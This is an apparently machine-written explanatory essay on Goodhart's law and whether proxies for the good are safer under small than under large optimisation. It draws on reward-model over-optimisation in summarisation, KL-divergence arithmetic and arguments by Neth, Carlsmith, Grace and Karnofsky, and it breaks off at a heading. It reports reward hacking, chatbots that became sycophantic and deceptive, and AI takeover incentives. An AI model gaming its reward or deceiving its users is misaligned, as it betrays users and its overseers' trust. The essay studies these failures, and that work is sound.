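# Whether an explicit model of the good is safer for small decisions than for large-scale optimisation

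## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An explicit model of the good is a formula, metric or learned score that stands in for what people value and can rank any option. A common argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, holds that such a model is a reasonable guide to small choices but a dangerous guide to large ones. The small choices are marginal optimisation, which means using the model to choose among options close to the status quo or to ordinary behaviour. The large ones are wholesale optimisation, which means searching all attainable options for the one with the highest score.

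In its strongest simple form, the argument starts with a score that someone writes or trains under ordinary conditions. The score ranks options near those conditions roughly correctly, but farther out it contains errors, some of them huge. A search for the top score tends to pick options whose scores are too high, because an inflated score is one way to come top. Hard search therefore tends to find the options that the score misranks worst.

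*Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers a powerful agent that optimises a proxy U for true values V. Without any malice, the agent will in effect seek out places where U overshoots V, even if U is locally an unbiased estimate of V. The problem grows as the agent searches more options. Smiles, for example, could serve as a proxy for happiness. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post on the same problem, notes that a smile on a human-looking face ordinarily indicates a happy human, but that this link disappears in a world where inanimate copies of people far outnumber people. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than ours and so score well on the proxy, but its score would be far below that of a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces, which would score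 the maximum.

Either half of the argument can fail while the other holds. A score may mislead from the first step, and in some settings hard search does no harm. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody had yet given a convincing statement of the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

### True goal, proxy and base policy

The true goal is what people ultimately value, which they usually cannot write down or measure in full. A proxy is a measurable or computable stand-in that a person or machine optimises instead. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the everyday examples of counting steps when we care about health and measuring test scores when we care about education. For an office worker who walks 3,000 steps a day, 4,000 is very probably healthier. Someone maximising the count would walk instead of eating or sleeping, keep walking while injured, or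 attach the counter to a dog. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if, in some neighbourhood of the starting point, raising the proxy also advances the true goal. Whether a proxy is locally valid depends on what it leaves out and how much of that there is to lose.

Unlike a step count, which covers only health, an explicit model of the good has to cover everything that matters. Neth sees a dilemma in this. A broad utility function, sensitive to very many features of the world, might match what people value, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one is easy to write down but ignores most of what people value. A learned score doesn't have to be written by hand, but it is limited by the examples it was learned from.

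The AI case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The OpenAI team's true goal was a summary of a Reddit post, in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), that would convey the post to someone who could not read it. They began with a language model that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. That model is the base policy, the system as it behaves before anyone optimises it against the proxy. They then showed paid labellers pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and trained a second model to predict the answer. This second model is a reward model, which learns from preference data to score an AI system's outputs. It assigns each summary a number r, and r(A) − r(B) is the predicted log odds that a labeller will prefer summary A to summary B.

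Finally the team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward, to train the base policy towards higher scores from the reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that the labellers liked better. Heavy optimisation produced text like this, for a post about a landlord who would not fix a fridge: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summaries of posts about an employee who watched Netflix all day and a man who wanted to learn gymnastics followed much the same template. The reward model scored this text highly. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it had been trained on a small amount of data covering a fairly narrow range of summaries, and presumably no labeller had compared anything like the fridge sentence with a normal summary.

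"Worse" can mean worse than the system was at its best or worse than it was at the start. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true goal falls. It begins at the peak of the true goal, when the system may still be far better than it was at the start. A stricter test compares the end of the process with its beginning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition of this sort from Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. A system can therefore over-optimise and lose some of its gains without ending up worse than it started.

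### Goodhart's law and the tallest man on record

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) divides it into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more formally. The examples come from basketball, with height as the proxy and playing ability as the goal.

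In the regressional kind, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player in the league, who was 6 ft 3 in when Garrabrant wrote. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. For example, someone who notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller will not grow as a result. The adversarial kind requires a second party with different aims, such as an aspiring player who lies to scouts about his height.

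The argument about small and large steps depends mostly on the extremal kind. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Yet a line fitted to the heights and basketball abilities of ordinary men, and extended to his height, would predict a magnificent player. Wadlow grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he kept growing as an adult. Height has many harmless causes among ordinary men, but disease is nearly the only way to get close to nine feet, so an extreme value of the proxy selects for a different process from the one that produced the correlation. Men of Wadlow's height are also so rare that including him in the sample would hardly change the correlation. This is how Garrabrant explains why a proxy can correlate well with the goal in the data but fail at extreme values.

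Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits the observed range, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are small there and large elsewhere. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For example, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Wadlow's case looks like a change of regime and the fridge summary more like model insufficiency, although the two are hard to distinguish for a neural network.

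A little arithmetic shows how this differs from the regressional kind. Let U be the proxy and V the true goal, both in standard deviations from their averages, and let them follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation ρ. Then the expected value of V for an option that scores u is ρu. With ρ = 0.5, an option four deviations above average on the proxy should be about two above average on the goal. That would disappoint anyone who expected four, but a higher U still means a higher expected V, however hard the search.

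Garrabrant then deletes every point outside a large circle around the centre, to represent a limit on what is feasible. Some points are drawn, and the one with the highest U is selected. When there are few draws, adding more improves both the U and the V of the selected point. With enough draws, the selected point moves along the edge of the circle to where U is largest and V is zero, which is average. The outcome then depends on the shape of the boundary, and the correlation no longer matters. In this toy case, hard search only loses the earlier gains in V. Wadlow's case is worse, since he would have played below the level of an average man.

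Regressional error is not always mild, however. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. No estimate is biased, but the highest one will belong to a bad action about nine times in ten. The normal case was safe because of how its errors were distributed, and a real proxy's errors may not be distributed that way.

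Extremal error is a practical worry because it gives little warning. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare regressional error to interpolation within the range of the data and extremal error to extrapolation beyond it. A proxy that will fail under strong optimisation may therefore show no sign of trouble under weak optimisation. They expect the four kinds to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation gets stronger. If that is right, a proxy's good record in small steps is weak evidence that it will work in large ones.

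### How to measure the strength of a search

The strength of optimisation is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If p is the base policy and q is the policy after optimisation, the divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over outputs drawn from q. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI gives a special case in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. If outputs are drawn repeatedly from the base policy until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that set's probability under the base policy. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats.

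The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence has a tidy formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

An output's percentile u among the base policy's scores is uniform between 0 and 1, so the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

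So n = 10 gives a divergence of 1.4 nats, n = 1,000 gives 5.9 and n = 10,000 gives 8.2, because divergence grows only logarithmically with n. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need n near 60,000 to reach the same divergence. The policy that produced the worst summaries in Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 250 nats, and best-of-n would need at least 10¹⁰⁹ draws to match it.

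The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that in general the formula is an upper bound. Their counterexample to the exact formula is a system with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better output nearly every time, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where any single output is very improbable, the formula is close to exact as long as n is not too large. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound.

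KL divergence is a rough measure even when it is calculated correctly. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, though reinforcement learning had moved farther from the base policy. Some of that extra distance evidently improved neither reward nor quality. KL divergence also measures only how unusual a choice is for the base policy, not what the choice does in the world. If the two outputs in the counterexample were to approve or to refuse every loan application in a country, a divergence of 0.69 nats would be enough to transform the country's banking system.

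### Four meanings of "marginal"

The loan example shows why the word "marginal" causes confusion. It can mean a small change in the world, which leaves things much as they would have been anyway; weak search, which KL divergence is meant to measure; planning only a step or two ahead; or a single decision by one agent among many.

The runaway summariser was marginal in all of these senses except search. It wrote a few dozen words about one person's fridge, was rewarded at the end of each summary, and had nothing to plan for after that. The proxy still failed. Making only a small change in the world limits the harm from a failure but does little to make the failure less likely.

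A finance ministry that chooses between two national budgets by forecast GDP is in the opposite position. Its search is only a best-of-2, at most 0.19 nats, but the consequences reach everyone in the country. If both budgets are ordinary proposals, forecast GDP may rank them fairly well. If one is radical, weak selection offers little protection, because the unusual option was already one of the two choices.

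Short horizons can also mislead because small steps add up. Neth imagines a university department that uses its publication count as a proxy for good research and ends up flooding the journals with variations on one paper. This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose that each term the department draws up ten plans close to its current practice and adopts the one that yields the most papers. Each choice amounts to 1.4 nats of optimisation, and over ten terms the total can reach 14, well above the figure for a single choice of the best of 10,000 plans.

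Manheim and Garrabrant use windmills to illustrate the difference between one decision and many. A builder who sites a mill using a map of wind speeds can trust the map, because one mill barely disturbs the wind. If many builders use the same map in the same area, their mills slow the wind and the map becomes wrong, even though every builder read it correctly. An AI system can be in both positions at once. One answer to one user is a marginal decision, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake everywhere, and Neth points out that a proxy failure matters much more in a system deployed at planetary scale than in a single human agent.

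## Philosophical arguments for and against a safe margin

Philosophers and essayists have given several reasons to doubt that a considered moral theory would hold up better under intensive optimisation than a crude proxy such as a step count. These reasons don't all support the same idea of a safe margin, and some leave room for quite large changes.

### Theories that agree about toothache

Hedonists about welfare hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain, while preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both would count treating a toothache as an improvement, because the patient is in pain and wants the pain to stop. The same is true of most of what a clinic or a school does from day to day, because people tend to want what pleases them and to enjoy getting what they want.

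Suppose engineers could build a machine that gives its occupant lifelong bliss, along with the false belief that she has raised children and written novels. A hedonist who searched all possible lives for the best one would choose a life much like hers. If she wanted real children, a preference theorist would consider her life a failure. Versions of preference theory that simply count satisfied desires also have a strange maximum. Someone could create huge numbers of beings who feel nothing and whose only desire is that two and two make four. All their desires would be satisfied, but a hedonist would see no value in their lives.

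The general argument is that a moral theory's fit with our judgements about familiar cases is little reason to trust it about extreme outcomes. We accept a theory largely because of this fit, but several incompatible theories fit about equally well and rank extreme outcomes very differently.

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one you are on. Past that point, one runs to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Carlsmith adds the example of classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering. The two groups have nearly everything in common until somebody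 maximises, at which point classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one.

Searching hard for the best option is not dangerous merely because two theories of the good disagree. If their scores were positively correlated and followed a joint bell curve, an option that scored far above average on one would still tend to do well on the other. In ordinary life the scores are correlated because pleasure mostly comes from getting things that people want. The bliss machine is worse than ordinary disagreement because it produces pleasure in a different way, much as Robert Wadlow's height had an unusual cause, a pituitary disorder. The argument is therefore strongest where a search can reach options like the bliss machine, which a committee choosing between two dental clinics cannot.

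The argument also proves less about small decisions, because moral theories can disagree even about the treatment of one patient. For example, a woman with dementia once wrote that she would not want antibiotics in such a state, but now she seems to enjoy her days. If she develops pneumonia, a hedonist would treat it, while a preference theorist might not, depending on whether her earlier wish still counts.

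A convinced hedonist can instead answer that the bliss machine really is the best outcome and our dislike of it is a prejudice. That could be right, but it needs evidence beyond hedonism's correct results in cases like toothache, because rival theories give the same results there.

### When one component is missing

A model of the good could also cause trouble by getting nearly everything right but leaving something out. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. A mind with almost all of our values but no dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself, and so spend its existence feeling that it had found things out. Yudkowsky also imagined an agent that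 valued everything except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He said he did not know whether such an agent was possible.

One premise of the argument is that some components of value are so important that losing any one of them ruins the whole. Another is that an optimiser will not protect a component missing from its goal when it has other uses for the resources. If both are true, and people who write down their values will probably miss at least one of these important components, the optimised future will probably be close to worthless.

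The probability of that depends on the number of such components, and Yudkowsky claimed only that there is more than one. Suppose the drafters have a 95% chance of capturing each component, independently of the others. They would capture both components about 90% of the time if there were two, but all of them only about 36% of the time if there were twenty.

The same omission can be harmless in a small decision, because factors outside the model make up for what it leaves out. If a film service ranks films by expected enjoyment, with no term for boredom, viewers will still not watch one film forever, because they will get bored and choose something else. The model works because it controls so little. If a planner also controlled the viewers' other options, or their capacity for boredom, their choices would no longer correct for the missing term.

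In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) raises the best-known objection. Yudkowsky's examples all set a component of value to zero, which Grace considers an odd kind of small error. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet systems that learn faces from data rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might likewise omit one. Grace guesses that writing values down in this way was closer to the plan in 2009. A learned model is more likely to value satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, and Grace sees no reason why that would be disastrous. People's values differ even after long reflection, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would, in expectation, be no worse for any one of us than a future run by other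 people.

The analogy with faces is weak in one respect, however, because a face generator produces typical faces, close to its training examples, and is not asked to find the image that scores highest as a face out of all possible images. In a later essay, on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe, Carlsmith draws this contrast with cats. A classifier with a rather odd concept of a cat can still sort new photographs well, but producing the most cat-like image possible would require a concept much closer to the right one, because the search looks for whatever best fits the concept. Carlsmith notes that current systems give quite reasonable pictures when a user asks for the most cat-like image, but leans towards the harsher test of searching for the input that the network most confidently classifies as a cat. Grace's evidence therefore supports using learned values near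 their training data, but provides little evidence about whether the options those values rate highest would be good.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Yudkowsky's emphasis has moved toward such a version. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he explains why his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts little weight on the old thesis. He now expects training to get some terms roughly right on familiar cases, with maxima elsewhere that are nothing like what the designers hoped for, rather than a near miss in which an AI cares about love and novelty but not music. Grace's objection is much weaker against this version, which doesn't depend on the AI lacking a whole component of human values.

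It still faces a problem that Carlsmith raises in the earlier essay. If any slight difference in values leads to worthless results under extreme optimisation, the same is true of differences between people. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's optimal universe nearly worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with experience machines or endless repetition. A person's values can shift a little after reading a book, so nobody could safely trust their own future self. One can accept this and conclude that no human should have that much power either, or one can hold that the differences between humans are small enough to be safe. The second response concedes that some differences are tolerable and leaves the question of how large they can be. Carlsmith observes that the usual argument doesn't limit which differences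 it applies to, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that a good outcome can be rare among the possible ones without being unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight and test what they build. The argument is fair for targets that people can recognise when they hit them. An engineer can see whether a plane flies, but it is much harder to see whether a universe is close to the best possible one, and people would get fewer attempts.

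### Maximising a best guess

People, like machines, can misuse a model of the good. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible, and Holden Karnofsky, one of its funders, argued in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that its core idea is dangerous if pursued without limits. Maximising X means putting everything else aside for X, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have the right X. Nobody in the movement can reliably define or measure the good, and its members disagree about it a great deal, including about whether a larger future population would be better or worse. They therefore shouldn't pursue their best guess without limits.

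Karnofsky's examples are mostly about character. A utilitarian might decide that a misleading appeal would bring in more donations for a good cause, or that breaking a promise would free up time for better work. Even if four in five members of a community thought that utilitarianism supports honesty, the rest would still deceive people unusually often, and the honest majority might then find honesty less worthwhile. Someone who derived every action from a formula would also risk being a bad friend. Karnofsky doubts that any formula reproduces all the habits and rules of thumb that people rely on to be decent.

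The argument for a safe margin depends on how much harm would come from pursuing a false theory of the good without limit. Suppose you are 80% confident in a theory, and pursuing it without limit would achieve 10 units of good if it is true and do 100 units of harm if it is false. The expected result is 8 − 20, or −12. A moderate course that achieves 3 units of good if the theory is true, and does no harm otherwise, has an expected result of 2.4. But if unlimited pursuit would do only 10 units of harm, its expected result would be 6, which is better than moderation. The calculation also assumes that good can be measured in the same unit under different theories, which may not be true.

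Somebody could reply that these troubles come from maximising badly, and that a competent maximiser would keep promises because trust is useful. Karnofsky thinks this is probably true for most plausible goals, but doubts that the case is strong enough to convince everyone who adopts such a goal. Spreading a goal among many people can harm it if enough of them pursue it stupidly. Karnofsky also thinks that honesty is good in itself.

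A commenter on the post agreed about integrity but thought that most of the pressure on people is towards conformity, because they want to be liked, grew up with ordinary morality, and would rather not look strange. On this view an explicit aim is a useful counterweight. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, thought Karnofsky was too kind to the movement. He thought that effective altruism does not require maximising, and that a maximising attitude had already done it substantial damage.

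Karnofsky's explanation for why things had mostly gone well comes close to describing marginal optimisation. Most members took a job at an organisation with an unusually valuable mission, gave an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, and otherwise behaved much as they would have anyway. They used the formula to choose a charity and relied on common decency for the rest. This was safe because their conduct stayed ordinary, not because its effects were small. Lying to one donor has very little effect on the world, but it's the sort of act Karnofsky was worried about.

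### Mistakes that people can undo

Karl Popper had a different reason to prefer small steps. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted piecemeal social engineering, which tackles definite evils one at a time, with utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. Every plan contains mistakes, and planners discover them by comparing what happened with what they expected. A government that reforms unemployment insurance can see roughly what the reform did and change it again, but if it replaces its property law, schools and industry all at once, it cannot tell which change caused which result. To finish, it will also have to ignore or silence many complaints, which are its best source of information about its errors.

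This argument doesn't require the plan to be accurate, even about small changes. A reformer with a poor model can do well as long as errors come to light quickly and are easy to reverse. The size of a change then matters only as a rough guide to whether those conditions hold, and it is sometimes misleading. In the 1950s, for example, officials put a small number of Nile perch into Lake Victoria. Nobody could reverse the introduction, and the lake later lost many of its native fish species.

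Neth proposes a similar procedure, called "chill optimization", in which we construct the best proxy we can, optimise it, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy and begin again. We need to know only whether the true goal is rising or falling, not how to measure it. Neth finds the procedure plausible for public policy and, if the system lets people switch it off, for AI. The procedure may not find the best outcome, or even improve on the starting point, since the first step could be a bad one.

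It can be hard to tell whether pursuing a proxy is helping or harming the true goal. Harm may appear years after the policy that caused it, or affect something that nobody tracks. Neth adds that the true goal can decline for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is still doing some good. Stopping would then be a mistake. Institutions may also have legal or other reasons to keep using a failing metric.

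Some reforms can't be made piecemeal. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in September 1967. Moving the lorries first and the cars a month later would have been worse than keeping everyone on either side. The theory of second best, in economics, shows more generally that fixing one fault among several can make matters worse. So taking small steps is good advice when each step works on its own.

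### Neth's dilemma and value capture

Decision theorists recommend maximising a utility function, but this leaves open which one. Neth presents a dilemma between broad and narrow functions. Only the narrow ones are usable, but maximising a narrow function such as income will eventually make the world worse if it leaves out things that matter enough. Neth concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost–benefit analysis and effective altruism. Neth does not rule out marginal use, allowing that a proxy can improve matters in the short run and that using one may be fine if nobody optimises too hard.

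We might avoid having to state a utility function by requiring only that preferences be consistent. Economists and philosophers have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. One such axiom is transitivity, which says that if you prefer a to b and b to c, you must prefer a to c. Neth replies that consistency is compatible with almost any aim, so an AI system could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone.

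A learned score is more promising because it can respond to thousands of features that nobody listed. But its designers still have to check that it is the right score, and they can do so only on cases they can judge.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where simplified metrics replace people's complex values and distort them. Neth points out that this distortion isn't obviously bad overall, since a simple metric lets people make decisions that would otherwise be too complicated. But on Neth's account it often is bad, because maximising the metric eventually loses more of what people cared about than it gains.

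Value capture also threatens the safe margin, arguably more seriously than a bad maximum does. Suppose someone buys a step counter to help her choose between the lift and the stairs. Her use of it is modest because she cares about her health more broadly and so knows when to ignore the device. If after a year she cares about the number for its own sake, she has lost the concern that kept her use modest. This can happen even though each decision was small and the step count was a good proxy when she started. Procedures like Popper's and Neth's work only if someone still remembers what the metric was for.

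### Small steps that add up

The same can happen to a whole society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future where people hand more decisions to systems that are good at increasing what can be measured. Profits and reported satisfaction go up, and for a long time most people are better off. But the systems get better at pursuing measurable goals much faster than anyone gets better at pursuing goals that are hard to measure, and people gradually lose their influence over society's direction. Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, they depend on people less, and ordinary people's interests may have less and less influence on them even if no machine seizes power.

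Both arguments deny that a series of acceptable steps must lead to an acceptable outcome. A proxy is valid only near a particular starting point, and each step changes the starting point. Suppose that each of a hundred reforms brings a visible gain but also destroys 1% of what is left of some good that nobody measures. No single loss would attract attention, but only about 37% of the good would remain at the end, and nobody would have chosen that result if the reforms had been offered as a package.

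One remedy is to compare the present with a fixed point in the past as well as with last year. This would reveal the loss in the example if somebody had recorded the good that was lost. It works less well when the people making the comparison have changed too, since they may no longer miss what has gone.

However, most improvements also come from the accumulation of small changes. Child mortality fell over two centuries through sewers, vaccines, better food and many other changes, without anyone planning the whole. The argument shows that safe steps do not guarantee a safe total, but it gives no reason to expect a bad total unless the errors share a direction, as they do when everybody relies on the same metric or the same AI model.

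### Caution from a bad starting point

Staying close to the status quo is attractive only if the status quo is fairly good. In an example from Neth, a society's true utility is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and both use up a limited budget. The best it can achieve within that budget is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If a planner maximises happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and happiness rises to about 4.25, which is then the total. With the same proxy and the same search, a society that began with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, while one that began with 2 of each rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

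Neth's general case against maximising a proxy assumes that the world is already somewhat balanced. Neth appeals to Chesterton's fence, the principle that a reformer should find out why a fence was built before removing it. One objection is that people also build fences for bad reasons. An adviser in a slave society who was allowed to recommend only small departures from current practice would recommend better food and shorter hours for enslaved people, and might never reach abolition.

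But abolition required only the judgement that one practice was intolerable, not a model that could rank every possible society. Popper's piecemeal reformer, who looks for definite evils, could also make that judgement. A very large change can rest on a comparison between two options that people understand well, whereas wholesale optimisation means searching everything attainable for the highest score. Someone can therefore be wary of wholesale optimisation and still support a change as large as abolition.

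### Filters and targets

Carlsmith applies a similar distinction to the design of AI. He grants that extreme optimisation for an AI's long-term goals will produce a world of almost no value unless those goals are exactly right or give real weight to something that is. But he denies that designers need to build an AI that optimises in this way. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to act against human control. Its values would then need to be good enough to recognise a forbidden action.

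An honest person, for example, rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action. An AI might have a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Schmonesty may work well enough as a filter, because it only has to reject the lies that the AI actually has a chance to tell. A filter that rejects the worst 5% of ordinary behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged applies only about 0.05 nats of optimisation, measured by KL divergence.

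That figure holds only if the AI isn't also searching hard for plans that serve some other goal. Suppose it is also told to make as much money as possible over ten years. It will then look for profitable plans that pass the filter, and the most profitable may be ones that a person would call dishonest but the filter would not. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and regards it as one of the two biggest for his approach. The other is how much weight to give the constraint. With too little weight, a large enough gain will override it, and with too much, the AI will be too cautious to be useful.

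Carlsmith suspects that constraints are nonetheless less fragile than goals, or at least less dangerously so, and notes that nobody has argued for their fragility as thoroughly as others have argued for the fragility of value. This limited claim seems right. Even the action that best fits "schmonesty", a slightly wrong version of honesty, is unlikely to be an attempt to take over the world, whereas control of the world would help with almost any long-term goal. Carlsmith still finds relying on powerful systems with strange motivations extremely scary, and thinks that people should try hard to avoid it.

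### Whether it matters that the model is explicit

So far the complaint has been about maximising, and it isn't obvious that writing the model down makes things worse. A written model has the clear advantage that people can challenge specific parts of it, which they can't do with an official's hunch. If a health ministry publishes the weights it gives to pain, mobility and length of life, a disabled citizen can find the weight that is unfair to her and argue against it.

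But a written model can also score millions of options, including ones no one has considered, which makes it suitable for intensive search. The official is slower, but she may notice that a proposal is bizarre even when she can't explain why, whereas the model would score it like any other. Karnofsky doubts formulas partly because he doubts that anything written down can replace this sort of reaction.

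A reward model is an explicit model of the good only in the sense that it produces explicit numbers. It shares the written model's danger, because it can score any text and an optimiser can therefore push its scores to an extreme. But no citizen can read through its millions of parameters and object to one of them, as they could with a line in a written model.

Designers could do without a score. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, each producing a movement in a given situation. Such a robot might tidy the house reliably without containing any measure of tidiness that it tries to maximise. It would have no tendency to find strange new ways to tidy, and no reason to take over the neighbours' houses. But it would not find good new ways either, and might not cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. Grace thinks buyers may often accept this, just as employers often prefer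 staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Unstated values are also poor guides, because people give different answers to the same question on different days and favour those who are near them. Leaving values unstated doesn't protect them from optimisation either. Neth mentions chatbots that became sycophantic and deceptive because their training optimised for users' approval, even though the users had never written down what a good answer was.

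## Theorems about proxies that leave something out

The advice to take small steps leaves open how small they have to be, and calculus gives part of the answer. Several theorems also describe what happens when an optimiser fully maximises an incomplete proxy, though their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

### How long a safe step can be

Suppose a list of numbers describes the state of the world, and the true goal V gives every state a value. At the present state, V has a gradient g, an arrow that points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The arrow's length is the rate of that rise. The proxy's gradient at the same state is p. A small enough move along p raises V if the angle between g and p is less than 90 degrees, which means that their inner product g·p is positive.

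A longer move is riskier because g changes on the way. Let L be an upper limit on how fast it changes, and so on how sharply V can curve. A step of t times p then changes V by at least

t(g·p) − ½Lt²|p|²

where |p| is the length of p. The first term grows in proportion to the step and the second with its square, so the step is certain to raise V only if

t < 2(g·p) / (L|p|²)

Léon Bottou, Frank Curtis and Jorge Nocedal prove the inequality behind this condition in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), with the signs reversed because they minimise an error. The largest guaranteed gain comes at half the limit.

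Suppose a walker in fog is 100 metres from a well, and her compass points 60 degrees away from it. If V is minus half the square of her distance from the well, then L is 1. By the formula, she ends up nearer the well than she began if she walks less than 100 metres on this bearing, and she is nearest after 50. If she starts only 10 metres from the well with the same compass error, the limit is 10 metres. If she starts 100 metres away but the compass is 89 degrees off, the limit is about 3.5 metres.

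So a marginal step has no fixed size, because the same flawed proxy can allow long steps far from the goal but not close to it. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a related inequality. For steps of up to 1/L times p, improvement is guaranteed as long as p differs from g by less than the length of g. As the world approaches its best state, g shrinks to zero, but the error in p may stay the same size. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) contains a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. If the gradient has a constant bias, progress is no longer guaranteed once the true gradient is small enough.

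A planner usually can't calculate the limit, because that requires knowing g and L, which are facts about the true goal. The assumption that L exists may also be wrong. A bridge can carry each additional lorry without trouble until one makes it collapse, and near such a threshold no step length can be guaranteed safe in advance. The condition still shows what a safe margin depends on.

### What maximisation does to omitted features

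In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so total resource use, which rises with every attribute, has to stay below a ceiling. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

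Their first theorem is that if this process settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Suppose it settled with some omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot could then lower that attribute a little. This would free some resources, because every attribute uses some, and would not change the proxy, which leaves that attribute out. Using those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the process had not reached the maximum.

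The proof fails if the omitted attribute does not compete with anything in the proxy. For example, a hospital that maximised the number of operations it performed would have no reason to cut down the trees in its grounds unless it needed the land for another operating theatre.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They want to maximise the sum of the four, but the sum of the squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The site starts with a random or chronological feed, which is good for diversity and well-being. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. As the site optimises this proxy, the total rises, levels off, and then falls below where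 it started. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. If none of the four can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

### The path from a good start to a bad end

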